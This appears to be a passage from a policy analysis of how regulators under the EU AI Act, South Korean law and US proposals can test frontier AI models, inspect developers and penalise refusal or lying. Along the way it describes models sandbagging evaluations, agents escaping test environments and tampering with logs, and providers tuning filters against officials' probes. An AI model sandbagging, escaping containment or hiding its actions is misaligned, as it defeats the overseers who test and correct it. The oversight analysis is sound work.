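The regulation sets no minimum or maximum length for an evaluation. The Commission sets a deadline for the provider to grant access and may extend it if the provider requests this, with reasons, before the deadline passes. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, wanted the regulation to tie the length of testing to the model's complexity and risk. Outside testers often get very little time. Under the EU's Code of Practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. A week is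 enough to run existing tests and find obvious problems, but rarely enough to design a new test, debug it and run it again. The Commission could take longer because it does not have to accept a company's release schedule.

### Switching off the logs

The Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider could read the officials' questions and adjust a filter or train the model to refuse them, which would make the model look safer than it is. Uuk supported the power for this reason.

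CCIA Europe objected that the law requires providers to protect models with systemic risk against cyberattacks, and that logs are a basic part of that protection. The objection is serious, especially when testers can access the weights, because if someone stole them during an evaluation, both the company and the Commission would want to know who had connected to which machine. The association proposed controlled test environments that keep logging on but protect the officials' confidentiality.

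A sensible compromise would be to stop logging what officials ask but continue logging who connects and how much data is transferred out. The regulation allows this, since it permits the Commission to disable logging only to the extent necessary.

When officials test a model through an API, they have no simple way to check the company's claim that it has disabled the logs. They could confirm it by inspecting the hosting infrastructure or by running the model on machines they control.

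### Who does the testing

The Commission can appoint outside experts in three ways. It can invite people to apply, and may build a standing list from which it later picks experts without a new competition. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It can also use a procedure under the EU's financial rules which, according to PPC Land, covers service contracts and grants.

Whatever the route, experts must have relevant expertise, be independent of any AI provider and be able to work "diligently, accurately and objectively", according to the text of Article 68 published by Mishcon de Reya. To judge independence, the Commission checks whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and reviews any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. It also considers whether the expert has tested models for the Commission before. Each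 expert must file a declaration of interest and stay independent throughout the appointment.

The Commission only has to take these links into account, so a contract that ended ten months ago does not automatically disqualify anyone. Other EU agencies look further back. Uuk notes that the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry within the past three years, and that the European Food Safety Authority requires declarations covering the past five. Yet Uuk proposed letting people come straight from AI companies until August 2028, because so few others are qualified. Uuk also proposed barring experts from joining a provider for 12 months after an evaluation, so that they would not write a favourable report in the hope of a job, but the final regulation does not include this bar.

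Experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them. A provider that thinks an expert is unqualified or not independent can submit "reasoned observations", but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove the claim. The Commission can also dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information or whose independence is in serious doubt because their circumstances have changed.

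CCIA Europe worried that if the Commission appointed panel members as testers, the same people might issue an alert about a model and then test whether they were right. The Commission can avoid this by choosing testers who did not work on the alert, but the regulation does not require it to.

### What changed after the consultation

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026 and accepted comments until 9 April. The final version gives companies more procedural protection but leaves officials' access to models largely intact.

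| Subject | Draft | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Logging of officials' access | Commission may have it disabled and removed | Commission may have it disabled |
| Scope of access | Includes all levels that employees have | May go beyond employee access, but must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives |
| Provider's duty | Give access in a timely and effective manner | Give access within the time limit, without constraints that materially impede testing |
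| Experts' interests | No declaration required | Declaration required |
| Provider's objections to an expert | No formal procedure | Reasoned observations |
| Live data from the provider | Commission decides how the provider shares it | Same, but the Commission may first invite the provider's suggestions |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

The change to logging may reduce what a company has to do. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the draft used the word "remove", which might have required a company to take monitoring software out of its systems. After the change, the company only has to turn the software off for a while.

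The last row covers cases where the Commission thinks it has found a violation. The Commission must then send the company its preliminary findings and let it reply in up to 50 pages. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) advised providers to prepare early because the access powers were broad and the rules for a defence were strict. CCIA Europe had asked for companies to have at least four weeks to reply, but they got three.

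Uuk asked for the regulation to state that officials can test a model with and without its safeguards. The Commission did not add this, which affects the imaginary developer's second claim.

### Testing the weapons claim at three levels of access

Suppose a developer says its tests found that its model gives "no serious help" in making a biological weapon, and the AI Office hires specialists in biology to test the model. They agree in advance that "serious" means an answer that would get a trained amateur past a step they couldn't complete with a search engine. What the specialists can learn depends on their access to the model.

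If the specialists have only API access, they send questions to the model as customers would, with every safeguard running. They can rephrase a refused question, split it into innocent-looking parts or pretend to be vaccine researchers. If any attempt produces a seriously useful answer, the developer's claim is false for the product the public uses.

If testers get no information from a model, it may still be withholding some. As a partial remedy, Charnock and colleagues suggest letting testers read the model's *chain of thought*, the working it writes out before answering. If a model writes "I know this protocol but should not share it", testers can see that it is withholding information. But a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so the absence of such a statement is only weak evidence that the model is not withholding anything.

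The developer turns off its filters and supplies a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it has not trained to refuse, so that the specialists can measure what the model knows. A seriously useful answer from this version shows that the model has the knowledge and that only the safeguards could keep the public from getting it. The specialists still need to test the normal version to find out how well those safeguards work.

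A poor answer from this version is stronger evidence that the model lacks an ability than a poor answer through the API, but it isn't conclusive. The company made this version and may not have removed all the refusals. The model may also be *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing worse than it can. After testing OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, the research firm METR wrote that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", in a passage that Uuk quotes.

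**Weights, with permission to train further.** The specialists' engineers can remove the model's refusals themselves instead of depending on the company's version. They can also train the model on questions with known correct answers, which rewards it for using what it knows. If its scores on other biology questions jump after very little training, it probably already had the knowledge. According to Charnock and colleagues, such *fine-tuning* gives a more reliable upper estimate of what a model can do, and attacks on its internal workings can uncover dangerous capabilities that ordinary questioning misses.

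Training the model further is the best available test of what a thief could do with stolen weights, but the testers might teach it the dangerous material themselves. If they train it on 5,000 papers about viruses and it then explains how to modify a virus, the developer will say that the original model could not. The testers can answer this objection by using harmless training examples, or by giving the same training to a weaker model. If the weaker model still can't explain how to modify a virus, the extra knowledge must have come from the developer's model.

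| Access | What a seriously useful answer refutes | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| API only | The claim that the public product gives no serious help | Whether the model lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it; whether a cleverer question would work |
| Version without safeguards | The claim that the underlying model lacks the knowledge | Sandbagging; refusals that the company failed to remove |
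| Weights, with further training | The claim that someone with stolen weights would gain little | Better training methods; questions nobody thought to ask |

None of these tests shows whether the developer reported its own tests truthfully. The specialists might get a dangerous answer in an hour even if the developer truthfully reported that its own tests found nothing, so officials would still need the developer's test records.

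The regulation expressly lists API access and weights, but not a version without safeguards (a "helpful-only" version) or permission to train the model. The Commission could probably get a helpful-only version from a company that already uses one internally, because the company's employees have access to it. If none exists, the Commission would have to argue that the model's refusals are a constraint that impedes the evaluation, or make its own version from the weights. The power to "modify the system state during interaction" seems to describe changing a model's activations while it runs, which does not change the weights. But if the company's engineers can fine-tune the model, employee-level access should include fine-tuning too. A careful access decision would explicitly name both the helpful-only version and permission to train.

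Officials can use a model's weights without taking a copy. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces through which outsiders can fine-tune a model and study its internal workings while the weights stay on the developer's computers. This lowers the risk of theft, but the developer's computers carry out every instruction, so officials have to trust that those computers accurately report what they do.

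### Why a clean result is weaker evidence

A single dangerous answer from the model disproves the developer's claim, but a test can find no dangerous answers for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge.

Tests can miss dangerous behaviour by chance. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 0.3% of requests, 1,000 test requests will miss it about one time in 20. Someone who then sends the model another 1,000 requests has a 95% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. This calculation assumes that the testers and the attacker ask the same kinds of question. If the attacker has thought of a better trick, the 1,000 safe answers the testers got are little evidence of how the model will respond to it.

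A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that before the test, officials think there is a 30% chance that the model can give serious help. Suppose also that a shallow test detects a dangerous model 60% of the time, a deep test detects one 95% of the time, and either wrongly accuses a harmless model 2% of the time. These figures are invented for illustration. After a clean result from the shallow test, the chance that the model is dangerous is

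$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.98} \approx 15\%$$

The same method gives the other three figures.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Shallow test | Deep test |
|---|---|---|
| After a bad result | 93% | 95% |
| After a clean result | 15% | 2% |

A dangerous result is convincing whether officials test a model through an ordinary API or with deeper access, such as to its weights. Deeper access mainly makes a clean result more convincing. Officials who get a dangerous answer through the API therefore have little need to argue over access to the weights, but they need the deepest access they can get if they want to say that a model is reasonably safe.

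Tests can also wrongly suggest that a model is dangerous. An answer may look expert but contain a mistake that would ruin the experiment, and a specialist in a hurry might miss it. Charnock and colleagues point out that more time and access also reduce such false alarms, since testers can repeat their work and put it in context. But officials can ask a second specialist to check a suspicious answer, and the company can explain exactly what is wrong with it, whereas a clean result leaves no answer to re-examine.

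### What can follow a test

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation by the AI Office under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level. Officials cannot use this provision on suspicion alone. A transcript in which the model designs a dangerous experiment would be good support for such a request.

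The Commission can also ask a provider to comply with its duties on documentation and on appointing a representative in the EU, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Oddly, the wording of Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask for a better filter, but not before it makes these requests. A recall must still be "necessary and appropriate", and in practice it would be hard to show that it was necessary without testing the model.

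A provider of a model with systemic risk may prefer to commit to a fix during a structured dialogue. The Commission can then make the commitment binding and close the matter. A binding commitment is easier to check than a general duty. For example, if a provider commits to blocking a category of questions, officials can test the model again with the same questions.

The implementing regulation allows the Commission to take *interim measures*, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The Commission must also make a *prima facie* finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. A few alarming answers from a model could help show urgency, but even if the model is dangerous, officials would have to identify a duty that the provider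 had breached, such as its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

The regulation provides for interim measures only before the Commission opens formal proceedings. Uuk called this limit arbitrary because a complex investigation could take a long time and uncover new dangers. After opening proceedings, the Commission could still ask a provider to withdraw a model under Article 93. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete interim measures, arguing that the Act does not authorise them for general-purpose models.

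### What a test cannot settle

An evaluation would do little to verify the developer's other two claims. Its first claim was that training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The model's answers wouldn't reveal that figure, but the source code might. The settings for a training run usually include the number of steps and the number of tokens processed in each. If the settings list 2.5 million steps of 20 million tokens, then the run was planned to use 50 trillion tokens. Officials could estimate the computation from that total and the number of weights. But the company may have stopped the run early or continued it later, so officials would still need the job logs to know what happened.

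The third claim was that no agent has left its test environment since July. Officials could check this by rebuilding the environment and running the model in it. If the model escaped in 30 of 100 attempts, and the developer had run the same model thousands of times behind the same barriers, the claim would be very hard to believe. The developer could answer that the barriers were different at the time, or that the model has changed since. Developers update their models frequently, so the Office should ask for the version that was in use in July, if the company has kept it. If the model doesn't escape from the rebuilt environment, the original may still have had a flaw that the rebuilt one lacks.

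Officials with access to the hosting infrastructure might be able to reach old connection logs. It is doubtful that Article 92 would let them read the logs, because the access must be appropriate to the evaluation of a model, and reading months of logs looks more like investigating the company. A demand for information is a legally safer way to obtain them.

Testers often need company documents to interpret their own results. Charnock and colleagues write that testers may need the company to disclose its training data, its internal test results and the details of its safeguards. They report that when METR tested an OpenAI model, OpenAI gave METR an *attestation*, in effect a signed assurance, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. The AI Office could instead demand the internal results and check for contradictions itself.

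### No publicly known evaluation so far

As of 5 December 2026, the AI Office is not publicly known to have tested a model under Article 92. Stanciuc reports that a Commission spokesperson said on 4 December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic. The statement covers only these two companies.

To prepare, the Office has published a workshop report on the qualifications and independence outside testers should have (the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). It has also asked experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations of models with systemic risk (the Commission's *Call for participants*).

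An evaluation could also take place without the public knowing. Uuk asked the Commission to publish a summary of each evaluation's findings, with trade secrets removed, but the final regulation does not require one. If the Office tested the imaginary developer's model and found that it gave serious help with biological weapons, the developer's contrary claim could stay on its website uncorrected until the Commission chose to act or make the finding public.

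## Entering premises, questioning staff and placing evaluators inside companies

When officials demand documents, the company searches its own files, and testing a model tells officials little about past events. Officials who can enter the company's offices avoid both problems because they can choose which records to examine and question the people who were there at the time. EU officials have long had this power over suspected cartels, and more recently gained it over large online platforms. Since August 2026 they have also had it over some AI systems, but not over the underlying models.

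### What officials can find on site

Suppose the AI Office could send three officials and an outside engineer to the imaginary developer, which claims that no agent has left its test environment since July. The company has already answered a written request for its connection logs by sending logs for 40 groups of test machines. The engineer asks someone on the network team to open the log search tool and sees 43 groups in the menu. Perhaps a colleague set up the other three in a hurry in August and never told the lawyers. An on-site visit lets officials notice groups that they could not have named in a letter.

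Internal messages are hard to get by written request for a similar reason. If the company searches for "escape" and "breach", it will miss an engineer's message saying "it found the internet again". Officials on site can open the channel where the team discusses its alerts and read everything since July. People who notice something odd, as some of OpenAI's staff did in May, often tell a colleague long before anyone writes a report.

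Officials can also watch how a safeguard works on an ordinary day. The developer's policy might require staff to review every alert within an hour. An official who sits beside the person on duty can count the unread alerts, ask what happens overnight and see whether anyone has muted the most frequent alarm. A lawyer drafting a written answer would probably describe the policy and might not know that staff had stopped following it.

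One visit can easily miss such a lapse. Suppose the developer switches off a monitor for ten working days to speed up some tests and leaves no record of it. If officials come for five days at a random point in a year of 250 working days, the chance that their visit overlaps with those ten days is

$$\frac{10 + 5 - 1}{250 - 5 + 1} \approx 6\%$$

Staff can fill some of these gaps from memory. Say ten employees saw an alert that the company has denied, and each has a one in five chance of mentioning it to an official. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

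$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

A company's lawyers or legal representatives answer an Article 91 request on its behalf, and they may not include any of the ten. In practice the ten would not give fully independent accounts, since the same lawyers would have advised them all, so officials should interview them separately and early, then compare details. If the duty engineer remembers passing an alert to the security team and the head of security has never heard of it, the ticketing system should show who is right.

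Interviewing staff would not have helped at Anthropic, because nobody there knew about the escapes. But where agents may have tampered with their logs, as OpenAI's agents did, an engineer on site can compare the company's logs with data read directly from the network equipment.

### Platforms, cartels and models

Nothing in the AI Act's rules on models, Articles 91 to 93, expressly lets officials enter a building, seal a room or choose which employee to question. Article 92, in the European Commission's published version consolidated to 27 July 2026, still gives officials access to a model only by technical means, which hardly covers a visit to an office. A company may invite officials in, but it then decides what they see.

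Large online platforms have no such choice. Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, lets the Commission carry out "all necessary inspections" at a very large platform's premises, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*. The Commission can also inspect certain other businesses that may know about a suspected violation. If the AI Act had a similar rule for models, officials could inspect the cloud company that rents chips to the imaginary developer.

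Commission procedural rules published on EUR-Lex explain that inspectors under Article 69 may ask any representative or member of staff about facts and documents, and record the answers. They may also seal premises and records so that nobody can remove anything overnight during a visit lasting several days. The Digital Markets Act, a companion law on the market power of large technology companies, lists similar powers. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces the list, which includes the company's duty to explain its IT systems and algorithms and the Commission's right to bring appointed auditors or experts.

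Both laws are modelled on EU competition law. Under Regulation 1/2003, Commission officials make unannounced visits, often called dawn raids, to companies they suspect of fixing prices, because members of a cartel are unlikely to send in the evidence themselves. An AI developer that has made an honest mistake would often be glad to help find it. But officials cannot tell beforehand which kind of company they are visiting, and the three unlisted groups of machines would be just as hard to find through a written request in either case.

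Officials can achieve a lot without entering a company's premises. Between December 2023 and December 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act against X, TikTok, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and Temu, based partly on information it had requested. The power to enter is probably most useful as a threat that makes companies answer written questions more carefully, and in the few cases where the answers look wrong and officials cannot work out why.

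### What the Digital Omnibus added

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the *Digital Omnibus*, and the amendment does include an inspection power. The new Article 75a, in the adopted text from the Council of the EU (2026), lets AI Office officials:

- enter the business premises, land or property of the company concerned, if these are in the EU
- examine books, data and other material relevant to their tasks, and take copies
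- ask staff for oral or written explanations, and record the answers
- seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires

Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* described the powers in an earlier draft as comparable to those in competition law. The AI Office has to tell the national authority before it arrives, but it can wait until it carries out the inspection to tell the company the inspection's subject and purpose, so a surprise visit seems possible. A national court may have to approve the visit first.

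Article 75a also lets the Office order a company to keep all the data and documents that officials consider necessary. This may be more useful than a seal when investigating an AI developer, since most of the evidence is on servers elsewhere. Officials who rely on Article 91 cannot order a company to stop routinely deleting logs.

These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The Office can use them on its own initiative or after a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. It has set up an online complaints tool, described in PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. There is no public sign that it has inspected anyone's premises.

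The power applies only to AI *systems*, the products that people use, such as chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises two groups of them. The first group is systems built on a general-purpose model by the company or corporate group that made the model. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude app appear to fit this description. There are exceptions, including systems in regulated products, in critical infrastructure and in the courts. The second group is AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

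The Act separates inspections of AI systems, such as the chatbot, from supervision of the models behind them. Officials may inspect to carry out their tasks under the section on AI systems, while the duties of model providers and the Commission's powers over them are in other parts of the Act. In July 2026, lawmakers had the whole Act before them and wrote a detailed entry power for systems, but gave the Commission none for models. It would therefore be hard to argue that Article 92 already contained a power of entry for models.

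In practice, the system and the safeguards around the model overlap. Both include the filters that screen a chatbot's answers, the people who monitor how customers use it, and the logs of this filtering and monitoring. An official checking whether a chatbot produces illegal images has good reason to examine all of these.

Officials may also come across information about the model. Article 75a lets the Office use what it collects "only for the purpose of this Regulation", which means the entire AI Act, including the duties of model providers. Suppose an official checking the chatbot finds a message about an agent that escaped in September. The Office would then know which record to ask for, and on this wording it could apparently send an Article 91 request for the message and the incident file behind it. The company would object that the official had gone beyond the purpose stated on entry,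 and no court seems to have decided the point yet.

Officials could not set out to check the imaginary developer's third claim in this way, because an agent in a test environment is not a product on the market. Someone inspecting the chatbot would therefore have weak grounds for opening the test machines' connection logs.

Location is another obstacle, because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco and officials may enter only premises in the EU. They could visit a European office and ask an engineer there to open any data the engineer's account can access, since Article 75a covers data "irrespective of the medium on which they are stored". The article also allows remote inspections. But the people who ran the tests would probably be in California.

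The Commission cannot easily fill these gaps with its powers over platforms. It could inspect Google under the Digital Services Act, for example, and obtain documents about the AI in its search engine. But according to the Omnibus's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), officials may use information gathered under that law to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees.

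| | AI models (Articles 91–93) | AI systems on the provider's own model (Article 75a) | Very large platforms (Digital Services Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter offices | No express power | Yes, in the EU | Yes |
| Visit other companies | No | No | Yes, some |
| Choose which staff to question | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seal rooms and records | No | Yes | Yes |

### South Korea's fact-finding power

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, goes further than EU law. Under Article 40, the science ministry can demand materials or send officials to investigate if it discovers or suspects a violation of certain duties, or if someone reports one. The officials may enter the company's offices and examine its books and documents.

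Some of those duties apply to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that the American state laws use. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. An escape from a test environment looks like a safety incident, so a credible tip about one could probably justify a visit.

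The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), which the imaginary developer spends on computing every six minutes. It applies, for instance, to a company that ignores an order to stop or correct a violation. The ministry also announced a grace period, lasting until at least January 2027, during which it would impose no fines and would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious harm to society. Most developers are therefore unlikely to face an investigation before then. South Korea also shares the EU's difficulty with foreign developers, whose offices in Seoul may hold few of the relevant records.

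### Four American proposals

Congress has not passed a law that specifically lets officials enter AI developers' offices, and section 705's inspection clause remains untested on these developers. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would let outsiders see more, and they differ mainly in whom those outsiders work for.

The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) goes furthest. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November. Maloy said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

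According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. How much the evaluators could check would depend on whether they could also read records and question staff. If they could only run tests, they would do much the same job as evaluators under Article 92. The attack on Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's own testing, so evaluators who came in only for a final check before deployment might have missed it.

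The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". These requirements would be almost impossible to enforce from outside, because outsiders cannot see how much of a company's research its models do unsupervised. A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would let federal evaluators request companies' own figures, including estimates of the work completed without human review, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. An evaluator placed inside the company could check such an estimate against records of who approved each code change.

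Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills now before Congress, but note that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress had passed it on the day the draft came out, the evaluators might not have arrived until June 2028.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Under both bills, outside bodies called *independent verification organisations* would do the testing instead of the government.

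Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, according to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* says that version would require the verifiers to monitor risk continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year, and would let a state or federal attorney general ask a court to block a model. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

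Anthropic's own draft, which Politico published in October, also relies on outside evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that companies could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls would cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

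Under that threshold, an evaluator who discovered that an agent had quietly broken into one small company would apparently have no duty to report it within 72 hours. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft's contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

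| Proposal | Who examines the company | When the government could block a model | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | If it seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft, with one Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | By withholding approval | Bill by a Democratic senator |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | If it is dangerous | No formal Republican sponsor |
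| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom companies may pay | Only for an imminent risk above the thresholds | Draft for lawmakers |

The White House has moved faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Unless the White House also specifies what the auditors must see, each company can decide this in its contract with them, as OpenAI did when it limited METR and Redwood to one week in July.

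### Should evaluators live in?

The main argument for resident evaluators is that they would already be on site when something went wrong. At OpenAI, a resident evaluator who read the same alerts as the staff could have asked about them weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Officials with only a power of entry need a reason to visit, and they had none in June.

Residents would also learn which systems keep logs, what the team calls them and who understands them. They would see near misses that no law requires the company to report.

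Voluntary access is unreliable because a company can withdraw it when it becomes awkward. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote that the companies' recent transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. Twelve evaluators at each of five companies would cost $30 million a year, assuming $500,000 each including overheads. That is $6 million per company, or 1.4% of what the imaginary developer spent on computing for a single training run. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private industry that would have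 to start from nothing. Finding 60 people who are good enough and willing to work for the government would be much harder than paying them.

Supporters of private verifiers have a better argument about skill. The Washington Examiner article argues that Congress shouldn't simply fund CAISI to run the tests because "the tests don't exist yet." Researchers still cannot tell when they have tested a model enough to call it safe, and several competing organisations might work that out sooner than one agency. This is a good reason to let outsiders develop tests for dangerous knowledge, which the imaginary developer's second claim requires. It is a much weaker reason to use them for the third claim, because a competent network engineer can already read a connection log.

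Secrecy is a more serious problem. A resident evaluator would see unreleased models, training methods and perhaps the weights, which makes the evaluator a target for spies and rival companies. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it. Reading a log on the company's own screen may also be safer than sending a copy to a government server. But evaluators will still remember what they saw, so a law should make them wait before they can join a competitor.

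The hardest objection to meet is that evaluators will grow too close to the company. They would eat lunch with the people they supervise, depend on them for explanations and perhaps hope to work there for several times the salary. American nuclear regulators, who have kept resident inspectors at power plants for decades, limit how long each inspector can stay at one site. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had resident inspectors, but leaking acid still ate through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid before workers found the damage in 2002.

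Rotating evaluators between companies would make them more independent, but it would also send people who know one company's secrets into its rivals' offices. They could spend a year at the agency's headquarters between postings, though the agency would then have to hire more of them. Private verifiers can also become too close to the companies they evaluate. Anthropic's draft would stop a company from paying for a good result, but an evaluator who wants the contract again next year still has a reason to please the company. Whether resident evaluators work for the agency or a private verifier, a second team could occasionally arrive unannounced and reread some of the logs they had cleared.

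## What happens when a developer refuses or lies

A developer can block any of the powers described so far by refusing to cooperate, or get around them by giving a false answer. Officials notice a refusal because the document never arrives, but they may never detect a lie. The threat of a fine for lying therefore works only if the developer thinks it might be caught.

### What each failure costs

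Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether the provider breaks the Act's rules on models, ignores an information request or answers it incorrectly, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to comply with a request to fix or withdraw a model.

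Christoph gave a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore information requests or deny access. Article 101 contains no such maximum. The figure probably comes from Article 99, which sets it for giving false information to national authorities or notified bodies, the organisations that certify some AI products.

The difference matters because a lower ceiling would have rewarded refusal. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion would have faced a fine of at most €300 million for withholding documents that proved a breach carrying a €900 million fine. Under the actual text, the fine for withholding them can also reach €900 million.

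Article 101 of the EU's AI Act mentions a "periodic penalty payment", a charge that grows with each day of delay, but does not give the Commission the power to impose one on a developer that keeps refusing. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can charge a platform up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses. With an AI developer, the Commission would have to treat a long delay as a reason for a larger fine, or presumably ask again and fine the company again.

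The American states set much lower limits. California's SB 53 sets penalties according to severity, up to $1 million per violation. A large frontier developer can be penalized for failing to file a required document or incident report, breaking its own safety framework, or making a false statement that the law prohibits. The law also bars smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but it sets no penalty for those that do.

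New York will fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one for the same failures, under the New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* (2026). In both states, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. New York's original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Cooley. California also cut its top fine, for "catastrophic" incidents, from $10 million to $1 million before the governor signed the bill, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

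New York's new office can itself charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it (New York State Senate, *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). But the statement contains nothing about safety, so the charge does not discourage developers from lying about safety.

Federal law relies more on the threat of prison. Wilfully disobeying section 705 carries up to a year in prison under the U.S. Code's *§ 4555. Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. Knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to the federal government carries up to five years under section 1001 of title 18, a general criminal statute that also covers statements a company volunteers. The general sentencing statute allows larger fines than section 705's $10,000, including up to twice what the offender gained.

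| Failure | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Section 705 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
| No answer to officials | Same | No penalty in the Act | No penalty in the Act | Same; contempt for defying a court order |
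| Refused access to a model | Same | No duty to give access | No duty to give access | Unclear whether officials can demand a test |
| False answer or statement | Same, for requested information | Up to $1 million, if about catastrophic risk or the framework | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, on the same subjects | Same as for no report; up to five years under section 1001 |
| State of mind | Intent or negligence | None stated; exception for good-faith, reasonable statements | Same as California | Wilfulness |

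The two state laws set no penalty for a developer that refuses to answer, because they create no duty to answer. However, a court can enforce an Attorney General's subpoena.

### Lies, carelessness and honest mistakes

The last row of the table covers a company that believed its own false answer. Anthropic would have given such an answer if officials had asked it in June 2026 about escapes from its tests. Under section 705 it would have committed no crime, because it did not know the answer was false. In the EU, the Commission's powers did not start until two months later, and even with them it would have had to show negligence.

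Anthropic could have argued that its written instructions described the machines as sealed off, and that the outside firm working with it had also missed the connection. The Commission could have replied that the company held records showing the connection and had not checked them. The Commission's argument seems stronger if it asked the question in a formal request, since a company with weeks to answer a precise question about escapes ought to check its connection records. It would be weaker if an official had asked in passing.

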